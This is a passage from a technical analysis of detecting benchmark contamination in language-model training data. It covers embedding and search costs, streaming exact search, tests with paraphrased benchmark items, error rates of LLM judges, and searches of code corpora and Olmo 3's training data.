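A DiskANN index with one 4-kilobyte page per vector would need about 96 terabytes of disk space for the third row. If its compressed vectors used as much memory per passage as those in DS SERVE, the server would need about 2.3 terabytes of memory, which a single large machine can provide.

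These figures assume that passages do not overlap, which would cut some test questions in two. Janet's question is about 70 tokens long, so a copy at a random position has a 27% chance of crossing a boundary between 256-token passages. Starting a new passage every 187 tokens would guarantee that some passage contains the whole question, but it would add 37% to both the storage and the embedding work.

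### Embedding costs far more than searching

An encoder performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads, one multiplication and one addition. Shao and colleagues use this rule to estimate the work of embedding a corpus:

embedding = 2 × parameters × tokens.

Comparing two vectors takes one multiplication and one addition for each pair of numbers, so comparing every passage with every test item takes

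comparison = 2 × passages × items × dimensions.

The table applies both formulas to the 6-trillion-token corpus and 10,000 test items, enough to cover dozens of small benchmarks or most of one large one.

| Encoder | Operations to embed | Operations to compare | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 million parameters, 768 dimensions | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 5,900 |
| 8 billion parameters, 4,096 dimensions | 9.6 × 10²² | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 50,000 |

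Even with the small encoder, exhaustive comparison adds less than 0.02% to the work. At 100 trillion operations per second, the comparisons would take about an hour. They would require as much computation as embedding the corpus only if there were about 59 million test items. An approximate index avoids most of the comparisons, so in a single audit it speeds up a step that was already a tiny share of the work.

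Embedding the text is expensive. Spiesberger and colleagues used an encoder with 8 billion parameters to embed 260 gigabytes of text in about two days on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about 384 GPU-hours. At four bytes of text per token, 6 trillion tokens come to 24 terabytes, 92 times as much. Embedding them on the same eight GPUs would take about six months, or 35,000 GPU-hours. A thousand H100s could finish in a day and a half. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the cost would be a little over $100,000.

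The true figure could be somewhat higher. At the measured rate, the formula gives about 750 trillion operations a second on each H100, roughly three quarters of the chip's theoretical maximum. Few programs sustain that, so either this one was very well tuned or the reported time and volume were rounded generously.

In a second measurement, by Wang and colleagues, a BERT encoder with about a third of a billion parameters took 3,054 GPU-hours on the older A100 to embed 1.2 trillion tokens. At that rate, six trillion tokens would take about 15,000 A100-hours.

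How much computation embedding takes relative to training depends on the size of the model whose data the auditor is checking. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and embedding takes two. An encoder with 8 billion parameters would therefore need 38% as much computation as training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same corpus, but under 1% as much as training a 400-billion-parameter model. *InstructRetro* used a small encoder and a 43-billion-parameter model. At the training speed that Wang and colleagues report, embedding took about half a percent of the processor time needed to train the model on the whole corpus.

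An auditor can reduce the compute needed by using two encoders, as CompactDS does. The auditor embeds the whole corpus with a small encoder, such as Contriever, and keeps the 1,000 closest passages for each test item. A larger encoder then re-embeds only those 10 million passages, which would take about 15 H100-hours. The first step would take under 800 H100-hours if Contriever ran as efficiently as the larger encoder did, though small networks usually use a processor less efficiently.

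The small encoder may rank a paraphrase below 1,000th place, in which case the large one never scores it. Some indirect evidence suggests that this loss is tolerable. On a 1% sample of CompactDS, Lyu and colleagues found that a model answered 50.8% of questions correctly when Contriever chose the candidates and GritLM ranked them, and 50.2% when GritLM did both. However, retrieval for question answering needs only a few helpful passages, so it can succeed even when it misses the particular one an auditor is looking for.

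An LLM judge that read 100 passages for each of the 10,000 items, at 500 tokens per item-passage pair, would process half a billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the corpus. Even with 800 billion parameters, the judge would add under 1% to the compute needed to embed the whole corpus with an 8-billion-parameter encoder. It would add more than a third if the encoder were Contriever.

### Streaming the corpus past the test items

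Because comparison is so cheap, a one-off audit needs neither an index nor a place to put the vectors. It could work like this:

1. Embed the test items and keep their vectors in memory. Ten thousand vectors of 768 numbers take up 31 megabytes.
2. Read a batch of passages from the corpus and embed them.
3. Compute the similarity of every passage in the batch to every test item.
4. For each test item, update a list of the closest passages found so far.
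5. Discard the batch's vectors and read the next batch.

The lists can be long, since keeping the 10,000 closest passages for each of 10,000 items takes about 1.2 gigabytes, at 12 bytes for each passage's identifier and score. A list of that length has room for an item's paraphrases even when the item also has many copies. The program can also record every passage above a chosen similarity, which makes it an exact range search.

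The work divides easily among machines. Each machine processes its own part of the corpus and returns lists of the k closest passages, and a final step merges them. Shao and colleagues prove that this gives the same result as searching the whole collection at once, because a passage among the k closest overall must also be among the k closest in its part.

Streaming therefore has an index recall of 100% for both copies and paraphrases. In the earlier example, the embedding kept 80% of the duplicates, the index kept 90% of those, and the judge kept 80% of the rest. Streaming would raise detection recall in that example from 58% to 64%, with the remaining losses coming from the embedding and the judge.

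### When an index is worth building

An auditor who expects new benchmarks can store the vectors to avoid embedding the corpus again. The auditor does not have to index them, though, because a program can scan them all for each new set of test items.

A fast solid-state drive reads about 5 gigabytes a second in sequence, so it would take four hours to read 72 terabytes. Ten drives in parallel would take 24 minutes. The comparisons for 10,000 items need about an hour on one processor and can run while the data is loading. Ordinary hard disks are far too slow for the random reads of a DiskANN search, but they are suitable for sequential reading. Four of them, at 250 megabytes a second each, would finish in 20 hours.

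Building an index takes much longer than one such scan. DiskANN took about five days on one machine to index a billion vectors of only 128 numbers each. At that rate, 23 billion vectors would take almost four months, or as long as 700 four-hour scans. An inverted file is quicker to build. Wang and colleagues spent 192 CPU-hours adding 19 billion vectors to one, after a few hours of preparation, which suggests about 240 hours for 23 billion. That equals roughly 60 scans, and the index gives approximate results instead of exact ones.

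An auditor can also check several new benchmarks in one scan. Checking each week's new benchmarks together would take 52 scans a year, however many benchmarks appeared. A developer checking its own corpus would probably never need an index for this purpose.

An index makes sense when people want answers immediately. A researcher who suspects that one question has leaked will want to try several wordings of it, reading the results after each search, which is practical at 0.2 seconds a search but not at four hours. A public service with thousands of users would also need fast answers. Its users might also search the corpus for other reasons. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025), for instance, measures the originality of a model's output by its semantic distance from the training data. For an open corpus such as Olmo 3's, one organisation could pay for the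 embedding and the index once, and everyone else could then check their own benchmarks at almost no cost.

Stored vectors go out of date, with or without an index. Vectors from different encoders are not comparable, so switching to a better encoder means embedding the entire corpus again. An auditor who used 35,000 H100-hours on one encoder would need the same number again for a better one of the same size. Alternatively, the auditor could use the new encoder only to re-rank the candidates that the old one found.

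## Tests with deliberately rephrased benchmark items

Detection recall depends on the encoder and the judge, even when the scan is exhaustive. Researchers test how well these components detect rewordings by creating altered versions of benchmark items, mixing them with other text and counting how many a detector finds.

### The 2023 pair tests

Yang and colleagues tested their retrieve-and-judge procedure against older methods when they proposed it. They had a language model reword questions from three MMLU subjects and translate them into Chinese. They also had the solutions in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises from OpenAI, rewritten in Python and translated into C and JavaScript. Each test used 200 pairs of texts, of which half matched an item with its own altered version and half were random.

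The score, F1, combines precision with recall, which here is the share of the 100 altered items that a detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table compares matching on ten consecutive shared tokens, three encoders and an LLM judge. The researchers used CodeLlama, a language model for programming, to compute embeddings.

| Altered items | 10-grams | English encoder | Multilingual encoder | CodeLlama | LLM judge |
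|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, reworded | 0 | 0.985 | 0.934 | – | 0.960 |
| Algebra, in Chinese | 0 | 0.179 | 0.939 | – | 0.990 |
| Sociology, reworded | 0 | 0.985 | 0.985 | – | 0.940 |
| Sociology, in Chinese | 0 | 0.020 | 1 | – | 0.950 |
| US history, reworded | 0 | 0.805 | 0.111 | – | 0.970 |
| US history, in Chinese | 0 | 0 | 0.985 | – | 0.980 |
| HumanEval, rewritten in Python | 0 | 0.938 | – | 0.903 | 0.995 |
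| HumanEval, in C | 0 | 0.774 | – | 0.438 | 0.974 |
| HumanEval, in JavaScript | 0 | 0.788 | – | 0.503 | 0.980 |

The zeros for 10-grams result partly from the test design, because the rephrasing program checked each new version for overlap with the original and requested another if it found any. Someone who rewords a question without trying to avoid detection might well leave ten consecutive words unchanged.

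An F1 score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Yang and colleagues use 0.5, the score for random guessing, but a detector that flags every pair gets 0.667. CodeLlama scored below 0.667 on both translations of the code.

The scores for unaltered copies give a rough estimate of how many random pairs each method flagged by mistake. If that number was the same for the altered items, the English encoder found 98 or 99 of the 100 reworded questions in algebra and sociology, but only 70 in history. It found 65 of the C programs and 67 of the JavaScript ones, while CodeLlama found 30 and 36.

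By the same calculation, the multilingual encoder found only six of the history questions reworded in English, but 99 of the same questions translated into Chinese. This difference is hard to explain, and Yang and colleagues say only that the method struggles with this subject. The experiment may contain an error, so the 0.111 is weak evidence about embeddings in general.

### Rare duplicates and false alarms

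Half the pairs in these tests are duplicates, whereas duplicates in a corpus are extremely rare. Suppose a detector finds every duplicate but also flags one in every 100,000 other passages. It would almost certainly have an F1 of 1 on the 200 pairs. In a corpus of a billion passages that includes ten duplicates of a test item, it would flag those ten and about 10,000 unrelated passages, so its precision would be 10/10,010, or about 0.1%, and its F1 would be about 0.002.

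A hundred random pairs are far too few to measure an error rate this low. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of unrelated pairs still has about a 5% chance of flagging none of a hundred. In a corpus of a billion passages, it would raise 30 million false alarms.

Random pairs of questions are also easy to reject, since they usually share little beyond their subject. In a corpus, the unrelated passages most likely to be wrongly flagged are the ones most similar to the test item, and a larger corpus contains more of them.

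Retrieving a fixed number of passages limits false alarms. If the ten duplicates are among the 100 nearest passages, the judge has only 90 unrelated ones to reject. When Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge against their own labels, it accepted 4.5% of the unrelated pairs for MBPP. At that rate, it would accept about four of the 90, and precision would be roughly 71%. This estimate is rough because the check used only 20 unrelated pairs, each judged ten times, so one difficult pair could account for most of the errors.

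A judge that needs less compute can have the same problem. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 of their judge's decisions about MBPP. On new pairs, it agreed with 89.3% of the judge's positive decisions, and its precision was 97.7%. But a quarter of those pairs were duplicates. If only 1% had been duplicates, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 56%. Researchers can recheck the accepted pairs with a second, stronger judge, as Spiesberger and colleagues did in their main search.

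### Why no single similarity threshold works

The pair tests used a threshold of 0.5 for both encoders on MMLU, but on code they used 0.6 for the English encoder and 0.9 for CodeLlama. Even with one encoder, the best threshold depends on the subject. Yang and colleagues compared questions within each MMLU subject and found that unrelated algebra questions resemble one another much more than unrelated sociology questions do. A threshold of 0.8 would work for algebra but would miss many reworded sociology questions, while a threshold of 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions as duplicates.

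Spiesberger and colleagues also found a gradual transition in natural data. They judged 128,408 pairs from the most similar 0.1% for each item. Fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share of duplicates rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and above 0.8 it was between 60% and 85%. With their encoder, a threshold of 0.8 would therefore miss many duplicates and still include a substantial number of unrelated texts.

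Developers still use fixed thresholds, but mostly to choose which pairs to examine more closely. *IronLLM* (2026), a paper on small language models for robots, sends instruction data with a similarity above 0.8 to an LLM judge and then to human reviewers. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a model for computer security, keeps pairs between 0.75 and 0.95 and leaves anything higher to exact matching. This could miss a copy with one word changed, which may score above 0.95 without being an exact match.

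With a judge to reject unrelated pairs, an auditor should set the threshold low or rely on rank alone.

### A larger test with harder negatives

Spiesberger and colleagues created duplicates of benchmark items in several ways. For MBPP, they had a model write five rewordings of each question and five new solutions, which had to pass the original tests and differ from one another in their text. For MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that a program generates from a diagram of clues, they generated new stories from the same diagrams. They then compared cosine similarity with three measures based on shared words: n-gram overlap, Jaccard similarity and the longest common sequence of words. In most cases, cosine similarity was best at separating duplicate pairs from other pairs.

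Nvidia ran a much larger test for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), its report on two open models. Nvidia altered every item in GPQA Diamond and in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks. The alterations ranged from random typing errors to paraphrases, translations and more abstract versions of the problem, and most came in four strengths. This produced 49 versions of each item, or about 14,000 in total.

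The unrelated texts were also harder to reject than random pairs. Nvidia used 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions as the unrelated texts for GPQA, and 731 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, for Terminal-Bench.

A small encoder with 0.6 billion parameters found 61.2% of the altered Terminal-Bench tasks and 47.4% of the altered GPQA questions, at a similarity threshold of 0.85, where it flagged no negatives. N-gram overlap found about a quarter. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, found 87.5% and 79.1%, respectively, and wrongly flagged one of the 12,763 negatives. The next table gives the percentage of items that at least one of the three methods found, for some of the alterations.

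| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Placed among other questions | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Paraphrase | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| Translation | 94.7 | 79.4 |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2 | 68.8 |
| Only the middle kept | 82.6 | 63.1 |
| More abstract version | 73.6 | 65.0 |
| Words deleted at random | 67.1 | 55.3 |

Some of the misses are reasonable. Nvidia counted every altered version of a question as a duplicate, even one that had lost most of its words and might no longer identify the original.

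The paraphrase figures are encouraging, but they cover only one kind of semantic duplicate. When Spiesberger and colleagues classified the duplicates they found in Olmo 3's training data, same-language paraphrases made up 9.9% of those for CodeForces and 19.3% of those for MBPP. The largest group was different problems solved by the same algorithm, which made up 63.2% for CodeForces and 42.9% for MBPP. Nvidia's test has no such category. Its more abstract versions are probably the closest, and the detectors missed between a quarter and a third of them.

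Nvidia's test is also weak evidence of how well retrieval would work in a large corpus. It required distinguishing an altered GPQA question from about 12,000 unrelated texts, whereas a pretraining corpus would contain billions. There were no false alarms at 0.85, but the true rate could still be up to about one in 4,000, or 250,000 false alarms per billion passages.

When Nvidia cleaned its training data, the judge received a pair only if it was among the best matches for a benchmark question and had either a similarity of at least 0.75 or an n-gram overlap of at least 0.5. Nvidia acknowledges that any contaminated sample that fails this selection stays in the training data. The judge's recall in the test is therefore best read as an upper limit for the whole procedure.

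### Translated questions

The multilingual encoder in the 2023 tests found nearly every Chinese translation. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, however, the judge accounted for almost all detections of translations, some of which were into languages distant from English. Few of the translations can have reached a similarity of 0.85. They may still have ranked high enough for retrieval, but the report does not give their ranks.

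String matching can sometimes find translations too. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a multilingual open model, states that n-gram matching caught hundreds of translated benchmark problems. In its example, an English training problem and an Urdu test problem contain identical mathematics and differ only in their instructions. Formulas and numbers stay the same in translation, so string matching probably works much better for mathematics than for history.

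A developer who translates its own training data can search the original text for benchmark questions before translating it. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a corpus of English web documents translated into 36 languages. Its creators removed n-gram matches with benchmarks from the English text first, because they expected the check to miss translated questions. This prevents a leaked question from being translated into 36 languages, where it would be harder to find. It does not remove translations that were already on the web, and an English paraphrase that passed the check would appear in all 36 languages.

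### Questions with different numbers

Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K test question that differs from a training question in little more than names and numbers. In the test question, Emil is 19. When he turns 24, he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's, and the student has to add up the father's and brother's current ages. In the training question, Diane is 16, and the same relationships hold when she turns 30.

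If a is the person's current age and T is the later age, the other two will be 2T and T/2 years old, and both are now T − a years younger. The answer to either question is therefore

2T + T/2 − 2(T − a) = T/2 + 2a,

which gives 12 + 38 = 50 for Emil and 15 + 32 = 47 for Diane. A model that had memorised the answer to Diane's question would get Emil's wrong, but one that had learned the steps would get it right.

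Yang and colleagues leave open whether such pairs count as contamination. Nvidia's judge labels problems that share a method and differ only in surface details or numbers, and Nvidia removes them if the judge rates the advantage as serious enough. *IronLLM* counts a sample only if both its meaning and what it tests match the benchmark item, and excludes related problems written independently. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) defines contamination more broadly than Nvidia does, including similar types of mathematics problem even without a direct paraphrase. Recall figures from tests with such different definitions are not comparable.

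An encoder would probably place Emil's and Diane's questions close together, since both are about ages in a small group of people. Retrieval may therefore be easier than the judge's step, which is to decide whether the shared method matters. Neither the 2023 tests nor Nvidia's had a separate category for changed numbers, so they don't measure how often either step succeeds on such questions.

### What a single vector cannot represent

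Better training might not overcome every weakness of embeddings, because a vector with a fixed number of dimensions can represent only so many distinctions. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit of this kind. Suppose a collection has n passages, and for every possible set of k passages there has to be a query that ranks exactly those k first. Suppose also that each of the k has to beat every other passage by at least 2γ in cosine similarity. The number of dimensions, d, must then satisfy

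d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k passages from n. The proof shows that queries for two different sets must be at least 2γ apart, and that a space with d dimensions has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d such queries.

With γ = 0.1 and 100 billion passages, the minimum is 100 dimensions for sets of ten and 905 for sets of 100, which is more than the 768 dimensions of an encoder such as Contriever.

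An audit, however, has far fewer sets to distinguish. If each of 10,000 test items has its own set of 100 duplicates, there are only 10,000 sets, and the same counting argument gives a minimum of four dimensions. Four may not be enough, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a 768-dimensional encoder must fail. Duplicates of the same item also resemble one another, so an encoder can place them all in one small region.

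*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves a stronger limit for specially constructed problems, where the number of dimensions a single vector needs grows exponentially with a measure of the problem's size. In these problems, the sets overlap in complicated ways. An audit that defines contamination broadly could come closer to this, since one long program may contain solutions to several exercises and share each solution with different programs.

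Existing encoders also fail on tasks well within the theoretical limits. Weller and colleagues built a dataset, LIMIT, in which each document lists things that a person likes and the queries are questions about who likes a particular thing. Each query has two correct documents. In a collection of 50,000 documents, leading encoders ranked less than 20% of the correct documents in their top 100. In a version with only 46 documents, the best encoder ranked fewer than 60% of them in its top two. Vectors optimised directly for the answers can represent the smaller version perfectly with just 12 dimensions, so the encoders' failure is not due to a lack of dimensions.

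When the researchers reworded the items in the small collection with synonyms, the score of BM25, a standard keyword search method, fell by more than 89%, while that of a Qwen3 encoder fell by 38.9%. New wording affects embeddings much less than keyword search, but it still lowers their scores considerably when the relevant detail is a small part of a document.

A test question in the middle of a long web page presents a similar difficulty. Nvidia reduces it by embedding overlapping windows of 512 bytes and using the highest similarity between any two windows. For a pretraining corpus, this would produce about four times as many vectors as non-overlapping 256-token passages, and the encoder would read every token twice. The perfect score for questions placed among others is weak evidence that the method works for paraphrases, because those questions were otherwise unaltered and n-gram overlap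 could find them. Nvidia did not report a test of questions that were both reworded and surrounded by other text.

A model that reads the texts themselves does not have this limitation. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and 1,000 queries at once, and it answered every query correctly. This supports using such a model as the judge for the final decision.

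## Searches of real training corpora for paraphrased benchmark items

Tests with planted rewordings show which rewordings a detector can recognise, but not how many a real corpus contains. The main evidence on how many there are comes from searching public training data for items from coding benchmarks. These benchmarks are suited to such searches because each exercise comes with a reference solution that a program can look for.

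### Rewordings of HumanEval in code collections

In 2023, Yang and colleagues ran their retrieve-and-judge procedure on samples of several training datasets, looking for the 164 exercises in HumanEval.

| Training data | Amount searched | Rewordings found | Share of HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | 4 GB | 31 | 18.9% |
| StarCoder-Data | 2.4 GB | 26 | 15.9% |
| CodeAlpaca | 20,000 examples | 21 | 12.8% |
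| RedPajama, GitHub part | 16 GB | 14 | 8.5% |

Sample size does not explain the differences, since the RedPajama sample was four times as large as The Stack sample but contained fewer than half as many rewordings. The Stack is about 3 terabytes, so the sample was just over 0.1% of it. A search of the full dataset would very likely have found rewordings of more exercises.

One HumanEval exercise asks for a function that converts a number to another base. The benchmark's solution uses a loop, while the matching function in RedPajama is recursive and also handles bases above ten. HumanEval and CodeAlpaca, a fine-tuning dataset generated by an OpenAI model, both have an exercise that asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. This is hard to call a leak, because a model asked to invent programming exercises would probably produce that one even if it had never encountered HumanEval.

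For CodeAlpaca, the judge checked only the closest example for each test item, so the search would have missed any duplicate that ranked second or lower.

Rates outside code varied even more. MATHInstruct, a fine-tuning dataset, contained rewordings of 769 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH (15.4%). FLAN CoT, a collection of worked reasoning examples, contained rewordings of 0.5% of MMLU's questions, including one that asks which meat goes in a Reuben sandwich.

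### Edit distance and syntax trees

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched much more code and did not use embeddings. They searched the GitHub part of the Pile (about 95 gigabytes) and 60 gigabytes of Python from The Stack for the reference solutions to HumanEval and to 500 MBPP exercises.

Their program slides a window the same length as the solution through every file, one character at a time. At each position it computes the edit distance, the fewest single-character changes needed to turn the text in the window into the solution, and converts it to a similarity score from 0 to 100. It keeps the 500 most similar pieces of code for each exercise.

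Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarism in programming courses, then compares those 500 with the solution. It converts each program to a syntax tree, which shows how statements and expressions fit together but not names or layout. It also gives a score from 0 to 100, and the final score for a pair is the higher of the two scores.

Edit distance and syntax-tree comparison each find some matches that the other misses. One MBPP exercise is to check whether all the numbers in a list are different, and the solution compares the length of the list with the length of the corresponding set. A function in The Stack called `is_simple` makes the same comparison on a variable called `graph`. The two score 79 by edit distance and 93 by syntax tree. Another match is a solution that someone had copied almost exactly but turned into comments. It scores 91 by edit distance and 0 by syntax tree, because a syntax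 tree ignores comments.

Riddell and colleagues counted a solution as seen if some piece of the corpus scored 100 on either measure. By this standard, The Stack contained 20.8% of the MBPP solutions and 18.9% of the HumanEval solutions, although its creators had already used string matching to remove both benchmarks. The Pile contained 3.6% of the MBPP solutions and 12.2% of the HumanEval solutions.

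The rates depend heavily on the similarity cut-off. The share of HumanEval problems with a match in The Stack rises from 18.9% to 39.6% when scores above 90 count as matches, and to 63.4% when scores above 80 do. Some of the extra matches may be unrelated, because short functions can resemble each other by chance.

The researchers then ranked the exercises by the average score of their ten best matches in a model's training data, and compared accuracy on the top tenth (the most familiar) and the bottom tenth (the least familiar). The table gives the percentage of each group that each model solved.

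| Model and training data | MBPP, most familiar | MBPP, least familiar | HumanEval, most familiar | HumanEval, least familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase (The Stack) | 72.0 | 22.0 | 75.0 | 31.3 |
| CodeGen-NL (the Pile) | 48.0 | 6.0 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| Pythia (the Pile) | 40.0 | 8.0 | 56.3 | 0.0 |

These gaps are large, but a tenth of HumanEval is only 16 exercises. Difficulty could also explain much of the gaps, because a short, common function is both easier to write and more likely to have a close match in the corpus.

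Riddell and colleagues checked this by comparing models with different training data. StarCoderBase models, which were trained on The Stack, did better on the MBPP exercises that The Stack contained than on the others. Models trained on the Pile generally did worse on those exercises, so the exercises were not simply easier. This is fairly good evidence that exposure to the solutions helped StarCoderBase on MBPP. The check is less informative for HumanEval, because the two corpora contain many of the same solutions.

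Contamination can also distort comparisons between models. StarCoderBase led Pythia by 23.8 percentage points on MBPP. The lead fell to 13.9 points when each model was scored without the exercises that had a match scoring above 80 in its own training data. This left the two models with different sets of exercises, which may account for part of the change.

The method's main weakness is that it chooses candidates by edit distance, so a solution written in a different way will rarely be among the 500 most similar pieces of text. The recursive list-flattening function from Olmo 3's training data, for example, would probably never have reached Dolos. A longer list of candidates would help little, since for 95% of MBPP exercises the 500th candidate scored below 72, and the researchers no longer found matches relevant below that score. Comparing syntax trees throughout the Python files would have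 avoided the problem, but Riddell and colleagues estimated that this would take 520,000 CPU-hours for MBPP alone. The rates therefore cover copies, renamed copies and lightly edited copies, but few semantic duplicates.

### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings to choose the candidates. They took a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data, keeping the proportions of the sources, and all of the post-training data, which consists of instruction examples, preference pairs and prompts for reinforcement learning. They compared each test item with about 350 million texts.

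The paper is inconsistent about how much data this was. The main text gives 260 gigabytes, while the sizes listed in an appendix imply about 67. The appendix gives the size of the main pretraining mix as 6 terabytes, probably because someone confused bytes with tokens. One per cent of six trillion tokens is about 240 gigabytes of text, which fits the main text's figure.

Neither this search nor the two earlier ones used a disk-based index. The 350 million embeddings take up about 2.9 terabytes, so an exhaustive comparison was practical.

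For each test item, the researchers took the 100 most similar texts from each of the five datasets. In another version, they took a random 100 from the most similar 0.1% of each dataset. Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair of test item and candidate text, and Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs that Flash had accepted.

The share of items with duplicates varied widely between benchmarks. For MuSR, the generated murder mysteries, the highest similarity was only about 0.4, and the researchers found no duplicates when they read the closest texts. For MBPP, every exercise had a duplicate among the most similar texts, and 99.6% had one in the random selection. For CodeForces, the main text gives the share of problems with a duplicate as 75.9%, but an appendix gives 77.5%.

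The search also found that the reinforcement learning data contained many test puzzles from ZebraLogic word for word. ZebraLogic, which Ai2 uses to evaluate Olmo 3, is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver works out from clues, for example, who lives in which house. The share of test puzzles in the data was at least 49.5% according to the main text and 70% according to an appendix. Ai2 has since corrected the error. An n-gram search of the same dataset should have found these copies too, so they are evidence for checking every dataset rather than for using embeddings.

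### Contest problems reworded as instruction data

The CodeForces results include some very clear paraphrases. One problem defines the "Manhattan value" of an arrangement of the numbers 1 to n as the sum of the distances between each number and its own position. For the arrangement 3, 1, 2, it is |3 − 1| + |1 − 2| + |2 − 3| = 4. The programmer has to find an arrangement with a given value or report that none exists. Olmo 3's instruction data contains the same task in fewer words, with the same name for the quantity and the same limits on its size. Two people are very unlikely to have invented this problem independently, so a person or a program presumably reworded the original.

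Another training example restates the harder version of a problem about cutting a birthday cake into triangles. The test item is the easier version, the special case where one of the inputs is zero. A model that had learned to solve the training problem could solve the test item with the same method.

Other accepted pairs are less convincing. One test problem is to count the pairs of positions i and j in an arrangement for which the product of the two entries is divisible by i × j. The training example is the same problem for any list of numbers, but its lists have at most 100,000 entries, while those in the test problem can have 500,000. A program fast enough for the training example might be too slow for the test problem, and speed is much of the difficulty in such contests.

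The researchers found duplicates of CodeForces problems in the data from every stage of training, especially the main pretraining mix, the instruction examples and the preference pairs. Easier problems were more likely to have duplicates, although an earlier version of the paper reported that difficulty made little difference.

The closest candidate was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, but checking the first 100 candidates found duplicates for 75.9%, so the researchers expect that checking more would raise the share further. The full pretraining data is 100 times as large as the sample, so a duplicate that ranked 100th in the sample would rank around 10,000th in the full data. An auditor would therefore have to give the judge about 10,000 candidates per test item to search to the same depth.

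### How much the judge's errors matter

Spiesberger and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds because the judge missed a substantial share of the pairs in which the test item is a special case of the training text. False positives raise the figures, and they matter more than usual here because just one is enough to count a test item as contaminated.

With the first judge's 4.5% error rate on unrelated MBPP pairs, the probability of at least one false positive among 100 unrelated texts would be

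1 − (1 − 0.045)^100 ≈ 0.99.

The first judge alone could therefore have reported duplicates for almost every exercise in an uncontaminated benchmark. If the second judge rejected nine out of ten of these false positives, each exercise would still have a 36% chance of having at least one falsely reported duplicate.

The number of duplicates per exercise is much better evidence than the share of exercises with at least one duplicate. In the random samples from the most similar 0.1% of texts, about 40 of every 100 were duplicates of the MBPP exercise. A 4.5% error rate cannot account for that many, so most MBPP exercises probably have many duplicates under this definition.

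The CodeForces figure of 75.9% is less certain, because the researchers found only a few duplicates per problem on average. In their validation, the judge accepted none of the 46 CodeForces pairs that they had labelled unrelated or merely related, but with so few pairs the true error rate could be as high as 6%. An error rate of 1% after both judges would give 63% of problems at least one false duplicate in 100 candidates. The figure could therefore be too high or too low, and only a larger validation sample would show which. The size of the existing sample is also unclear, since the main text gives 190 pairs and the appendix tables add up to 219.

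The judge also used different criteria for the two benchmarks, so the 75.9% and the 100% do not measure quite the same thing. For MBPP, it accepted a pair if the training text posed the same task or a harder one that included it. For CodeForces, it could also accept a pair if the two problems shared a key insight, or if the training problem solved a significant part of the test problem.

### Paraphrases and looser kinds of duplicate

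The researchers had a language model sort 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs and 1,200 MBPP pairs by how the two texts in each pair were related. The table gives the percentage of pairs in each category.

| Relation of the training text to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word | 15.3 | 2.2 |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3 | 7.9 |
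| Same task in another human language | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Opposite question with the same logic | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| More general problem | 8.0 | 22.6 |
| Different problem solved by the same algorithm | 63.2 | 42.9 |

If contamination is defined as a copy, paraphrase or translation, only the first four rows count. They make up 27.1% of the CodeForces pairs and 30.4% of the MBPP pairs, so about 70% of the confirmed duplicates would not qualify. The share of test items with at least one duplicate would also fall, but these figures don't show by how much, because a few items could account for most of the paraphrases.

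The last row includes some quite distant pairs. In one, the MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training example is to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second, so the standard method, Kadane's algorithm, solves both. Spotting this substitution is most of the difficulty of the test exercise, so a model that had learned only the algorithm would still have to work it out.

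### Whether MBPP's duplicates are just ordinary code

Crowd workers wrote MBPP's short exercises, and many of them are everyday programming tasks, such as picking the even numbers out of a list, sorting a dictionary by value or calculating the volume of a sphere. Code for these tasks would be common on the web even if MBPP had never existed.

The matches printed in the paper mostly support this objection. The match for the dictionary exercise is a one-line Python example with a comment in Chinese. The match for reversing the vowels in a word is a Java program that appears to be coding interview practice. Neither has any visible connection to MBPP.

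The match for the sphere exercise is a C-style function that returns `(4/3) * M_PI * pow(x, 3)`. In C and related languages, `4/3` is integer division and gives 1, so the function omits a quarter of the volume. The judge still classed the pair as equivalent because its instructions were to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions. A model could learn what the task is from this text, but the formula would give the wrong answer.

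The contrast between benchmarks also suggests that the duplicates did not come mainly from people copying or rewording a published benchmark. Every one of MBPP's everyday exercises had duplicates, while none of MuSR's long generated stories did. If copying and rewording were the main source, coverage would probably be patchier, as it was for HumanEval in the 2023 samples.

A direct test would be to write several hundred new exercises in the style of MBPP and count their duplicates in the same corpus. If the new exercises had about as many duplicates as the MBPP ones, the MBPP count would reflect how common such tasks are. If MBPP had more, the difference would be a better estimate of how much leaked from the benchmark.

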